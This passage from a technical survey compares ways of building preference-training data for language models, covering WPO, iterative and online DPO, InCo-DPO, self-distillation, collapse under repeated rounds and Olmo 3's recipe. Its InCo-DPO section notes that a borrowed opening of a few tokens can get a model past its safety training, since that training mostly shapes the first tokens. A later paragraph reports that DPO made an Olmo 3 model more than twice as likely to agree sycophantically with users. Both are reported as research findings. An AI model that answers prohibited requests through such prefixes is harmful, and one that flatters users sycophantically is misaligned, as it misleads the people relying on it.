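Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, kept the model and the responses as they were and changed how much each pair counts. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) multiplies the DPO loss on a pair by a weight for each response:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{WPO}} = w(x, y_w)\, w(x, y_l)\, \ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}, \qquad w(x,y) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\Big).$$

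Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Training treats the weights as constants, so the policy cannot lower the loss just by making a difficult pair less likely.

The idea comes from imagining that the policy wrote endless pairs of responses to the dataset's prompts and the developer kept only the pairs already in the dataset. Each pair would appear in proportion to the product of the policy's probabilities for its two responses. Weights equal to that product would imitate self-generated data, but they fail for the same reason as exact importance weights. In the earlier example of two 200-token responses, the policy's own response would count $e^{140}$ times as much as the borrowed one. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens reduces this factor to $e^{0.7}$, or about 2. The borrowed response then keeps some influence, and the method doesn't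 need the other author's probabilities, but the weighting only shifts the data partway toward what the policy would write.

The denominator corrects for positions where many words would fit. If the policy gives ten words a probability of 0.1 each, any of them is typical of its writing, even though 0.1 looks low. The sum of the squared probabilities is also 0.1, so the ratio is 1. Without this correction, WPO would give more weight to prompts on which the policy is confident.

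WPO adds almost no computation, since teacher forcing already produces the distributions it needs. A Mistral 7B model trained on UltraFeedback pairs written by other models reached a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 20.6% with DPO, 22.0% with uncorrected weights and 24.4% with full WPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 28.2% with DPO and 33.8% with WPO. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the chosen response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. This fits the evidence from Baichuan2-13B that the source of the rejected response matters more than the source of the chosen one.

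Weighting cannot supply responses that the dataset lacks, and Llama still did better when it trained on its own responses. WPO can also damage other abilities. On data that mixed Llama's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 75.1% after DPO but 66.7% after WPO. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) later used WPO on a similar mixture, with responses from Qwen2.5-72B instead of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama's win rate was 36.1%, compared with 48.1% after DPO on its own responses, and they suspect that it forgot earlier abilities. Gemma-2-9B did better with WPO on the mixture (72.3%) than with DPO on its own responses (68.4%).

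### Letting the policy write the pairs

The simplest way to get self-generated pairs is to sample them once, before training. Wang and colleagues had the policy write five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Using more than five samples brought little gain. These pairs gradually go out of date as training changes the policy.

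Iterative DPO repeats the procedure with the updated policy, which often also becomes the new reference model. Yu and colleagues report a score of 61.0 on their own image benchmark after three rounds, up from 59.3 after one. But they describe dividing one finished dataset into three parts and updating the reference model between them, so the gain may come from the newer reference models rather than fresher responses.

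In online DPO, a judge compares new responses from the model before every update. Tang and colleagues trained models this way with a related loss, and their online runs generally did better than training on fixed pairs.

When a model trains on fresh responses, most of the compute goes to generating them. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage also trains this way, and for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model it used 20 groups of processors to generate responses and 8 to train. The training processors still spent 75% of their time waiting for responses. Those responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so the imbalance would be smaller for ordinary chat. This kind of training also needs a judge at every step, which in practice means a reward model whose accuracy can fall as the policy drifts.

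Training a model on pairs of its own answers does not help if the judge selects the pairs badly. Yu and colleagues had their model write 32 answers to each question and compared two ways of pairing them. Selecting by outcome, which can miss faulty reasoning behind a correct final answer, lowered the model's average on three image benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8. In the other method, the judge scored each answer three times on every item of a checklist for that question. The chosen answer had to get nearly all the essential points right, and the rejected one had to miss at least one or get two partly wrong. This method raised the average from 81.1 to 82.7.

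### Borrowing only the first few words

InCo-DPO combines text from a stronger model and the policy within each response. The stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens, and the policy writes the rest. Five responses are generated this way for each prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst as usual. The stronger model adds little computation because it writes so few tokens.

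Wang and colleagues chose this design after finding that neither source was always better. A Mistral 7B model that had only had supervised fine-tuning reached a clearly higher win rate when trained on pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B than on its own pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, which had fuller training, did better with their own pairs. The same split appeared between Zephyr and Llama in the earlier comparison of sources. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

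| Model | Borrowed pairs | Self-generated pairs | Borrowed opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46.9% | 48.1% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.8% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.7% | 50.4% | 56.1% |

For Gemma-2-9B, the average reward score was 0.147 for the model's own responses, 0.151 for Qwen's and 0.150 for those with a borrowed opening, so borrowing a few tokens closed most of the gap in reward. The average WPO weight, which measures how typical a response is of the model, was 0.91 for its own responses, 0.54 for Qwen's and 0.90 for those with a borrowed opening. Longer openings made the responses less typical, and openings beyond about 50 tokens also lowered the reward score. Part of the gain in win rate may come from tuning, since Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and opening length for InCo-DPO but used another paper's recommended settings for self-generated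 pairs.

Another method is to have the policy rewrite Qwen's whole response in its own style. Gemma-2-9B scored 68.4% after DPO with these rewrites, no better than with its own responses. A rewriting prompt that worked for Gemma could lower the reward scores of Llama's responses.

A borrowed opening can lead a model to write something it would otherwise decline to write. In one example, the policy had declined to describe a specific event, but after the opening "A few years ago" it described one in detail and got a higher reward score. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so a borrowed opening could also lead a model to answer a request it should refuse. The experiments don't test this, and their training prompts did not cover safety.

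### Learning from demonstrations in the model's own words

Self-distillation uses outside responses without asking the model to copy them. In the method of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the policy first answers a prompt $x$ on its own. A second copy of the model gets the same prompt together with an expert's demonstration $c$. It processes the policy's answer by teacher forcing and computes, at each position, which tokens it would have predicted. Training then moves the policy's predictions toward those of the better-informed copy. The objective is to minimise

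$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

This is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward $\log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$. A response gets a high reward if the demonstration makes it more probable, even if its wording is quite different from the demonstration's. The method needs no reward model and no rejected responses, so a developer could use the chosen responses in a preference dataset as demonstrations. The experiments didn't use preference data, however.

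On a test of tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of tasks alone and 100% with the right demonstration in its prompt. The prompted model diverged from the original by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned to imitate the demonstrations. The prompted model was therefore a good teacher whose responses were still similar to the policy's. Self-distillation also worked better than training on a fixed set of the teacher's responses, so it helped to train on text the policy wrote.

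Self-distillation had a large advantage over imitation for a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. When the demonstrations gave answers to medical questions without reasoning, imitation lowered the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its reasoning, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%.

Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it beat supervised fine-tuning by seven points for a 14-billion-parameter model and by four for a 7-billion one, but did worse at 3 billion. Models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, although their own prompts included no such text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixed this.

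### When repeated rounds oscillate or collapse

Every method that samples from the policy lets the model influence its next training data. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed the consequences for IPO and derived similar results for DPO. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the responses in the data, the ideal IPO policy, in the notation used here for DPO, is

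$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]\Big).$$

A response therefore gains probability according to how often it beats the responses in the data, so the result depends on which responses the data contain. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 95%. If the data consist mostly of C, B wins far more often than A, and training favours B even though people usually prefer A to both. If the data consist mostly of B, training favours A. Such reversals cannot happen when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

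Even then, sampling affects how strongly the policy concentrates on its most likely response. Suppose again that people prefer A to B 60% of the time, and that A and B beat a poor response C 99% and 98.5% of the time. If the data is almost all C, the win rates of A and B differ by only half a percentage point, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.05. If the data is split equally between A and B, their average win rates are 55% and 45%, and training multiplies the odds by 2.7. A good policy writes mostly good responses, so training on its own samples separates those responses more sharply.

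Repeated rounds can compound this effect. Suppose a policy writes only A and B, equally often at first. Each round with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $e$. If the reference model never changes, the policy settles on writing A 73% of the time. If each round's policy becomes the next reference model, the odds of A over B reach about 22,000 to 1 after ten rounds, even though 40% of people prefer B. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy updated this way eventually collapses onto a single response if preferences are consistent enough. A reference model partway between the original and the latest policy prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become highly concentrated.

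Circular preferences can make the policy oscillate. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. When the policy writes mostly A, C is the response most likely to win, so the next round of training shifts the policy towards C, and the round after that towards B. With $\beta = 0.1$, a fixed reference model that gives all three equal probability and data written entirely by the latest policy, the oscillation never dies out. If half of the data come from a fixed, even mixture of the three responses, the policy converges to writing each a third of the time. Mixing in fixed data, updating less strongly and keeping an older reference model all make oscillation less likely.

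Chen and colleagues checked these results by simulating thousands of rounds on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, with four responses per prompt, but they did not train a language model. They built the circular cases by comparing each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, so the simulations do not measure how often real preferences are circular. Collapse seems the more practical concern, because a collapsed policy produces pairs of nearly identical responses, for which likelihood displacement is worst.

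### The limit of what the model can write

Sampling from the policy can only reinforce good responses that it already sometimes produces. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, five samples will include a correct solution 0.5% of the time, and 64 samples about 6% of the time. If it never solves the problem, a judge can at best pick the least bad attempt. Gains on easier problems may raise the success rate on harder ones, but facts the model has never encountered have to come from an outside source.

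Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened after their model's training data ended. The original model answered none of the questions about these disasters correctly, so pairs of its own answers could not have taught it the facts. Self-distillation, with the source text in the second copy's prompt, raised accuracy to 89%, while imitating question-and-answer pairs raised it to 80%. On questions that depended on the same facts less directly, the scores were 98% and 80%.

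The experiments on new skills also suggest that demonstrations can extend what a model can do. A question counted as solved if any of up to 128 attempts was correct. Training that only makes a model's usual answers more frequent would help less as the number of attempts grows, but the advantage of self-distillation persisted throughout.

### What open training recipes do

Recent open recipes use both sources, in different stages. Tülu 3 and its successor Olmo 3 start with supervised fine-tuning, continue with DPO, and finish with reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, much of it scored by automatic checks. For DPO, Tülu 3 uses responses from a varied pool of models, judged by a language model. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 uses 200,000 pairs in which a response from Qwen3 32B is preferred to one from Qwen3 0.6B. *Olmo 3* attributes this choice to there being too few open reasoning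 models to form a varied pool. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter version after each stage.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

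Training on pairs in which both responses came from other models improved three of these four scores but made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions. Training on its own responses more than reversed that loss. Reinforcement learning also produced larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. A longer reinforcement learning run raised the mathematics score to 78.1 but brought the score on open-ended requests back to 69.1.

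Pairing a larger model's responses with a smaller model's may not work as well for other models. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) started with an older preference dataset, which had responses from many models and preferences from a judge. They made a second version by having Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B answer the same prompts, then trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version. The original data improved every model's average score. The Qwen3 pairs made three models worse and helped the other three much less than the original data did, or not at all.

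They attribute this to style, which reveals the label when one model always writes the chosen response. If a habit appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, it alone predicts the label with accuracy $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|p_c - p_r|$. If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, headings predict the label 75% of the time. More data from the same two models would not weaken this cue. Drawing the responses from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average gain for three of the four models tested, for instance from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma-2-2B. All these gains remained well below those from the original data, so judging the responses probably matters too. Curci and colleagues turned off the generators' reasoning, which may partly explain why their results differ from Olmo 3's.

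*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an Olmo 3 model trained on a broader mix of 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models, 125,000 judged by GPT and 10,000 from longer conversations. The 7-billion-parameter version became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not undo the change. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the Qwen pairs alone. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, but this does not necessarily remove a habit learned from other models' responses, especially if the rewards don't penalise that habit.

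### Fixed data for long tasks

Fresh responses take the most time and money when each one involves many actions outside the model. A research agent, for example, searches the web, reads pages and decides what to look for next. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that fifty steps of training such an agent with online reinforcement learning cost about $350 in search fees, and that each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Bursts of searches also risked hitting the search service's limits, and the web changes during training.

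OffSeeker, an agent based on Qwen3-8B, learned entirely from fixed data. It first imitated 33,000 successful runs by stronger models. The resulting model then attempted each of a set of tasks several times, and a language model scored the attempts. Pairing the two best with the two worst gave about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO. Although these pairs were fixed, the model had written them itself just before DPO began.

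DPO improved OffSeeker on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. With this training, OffSeeker beat WebExplorer-8B, which was trained with online reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks. It trailed on the other three, scoring 26.6% against 31.8% on a Chinese test of difficult web searches, for example. The two agents learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of online training.

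The paper lists OffSeeker's search costs as zero because DPO and fine-tuning require no searches, but collecting the data did require them. At the paper's price of a dollar per thousand searches, 33,000 runs with about 11 tool calls each would cost up to roughly $370, not counting discarded runs. Developers can avoid that expense by reusing the published data, but unless they train the same starting model as OffSeeker, the responses in the 21,000 preference pairs will come from a different model.
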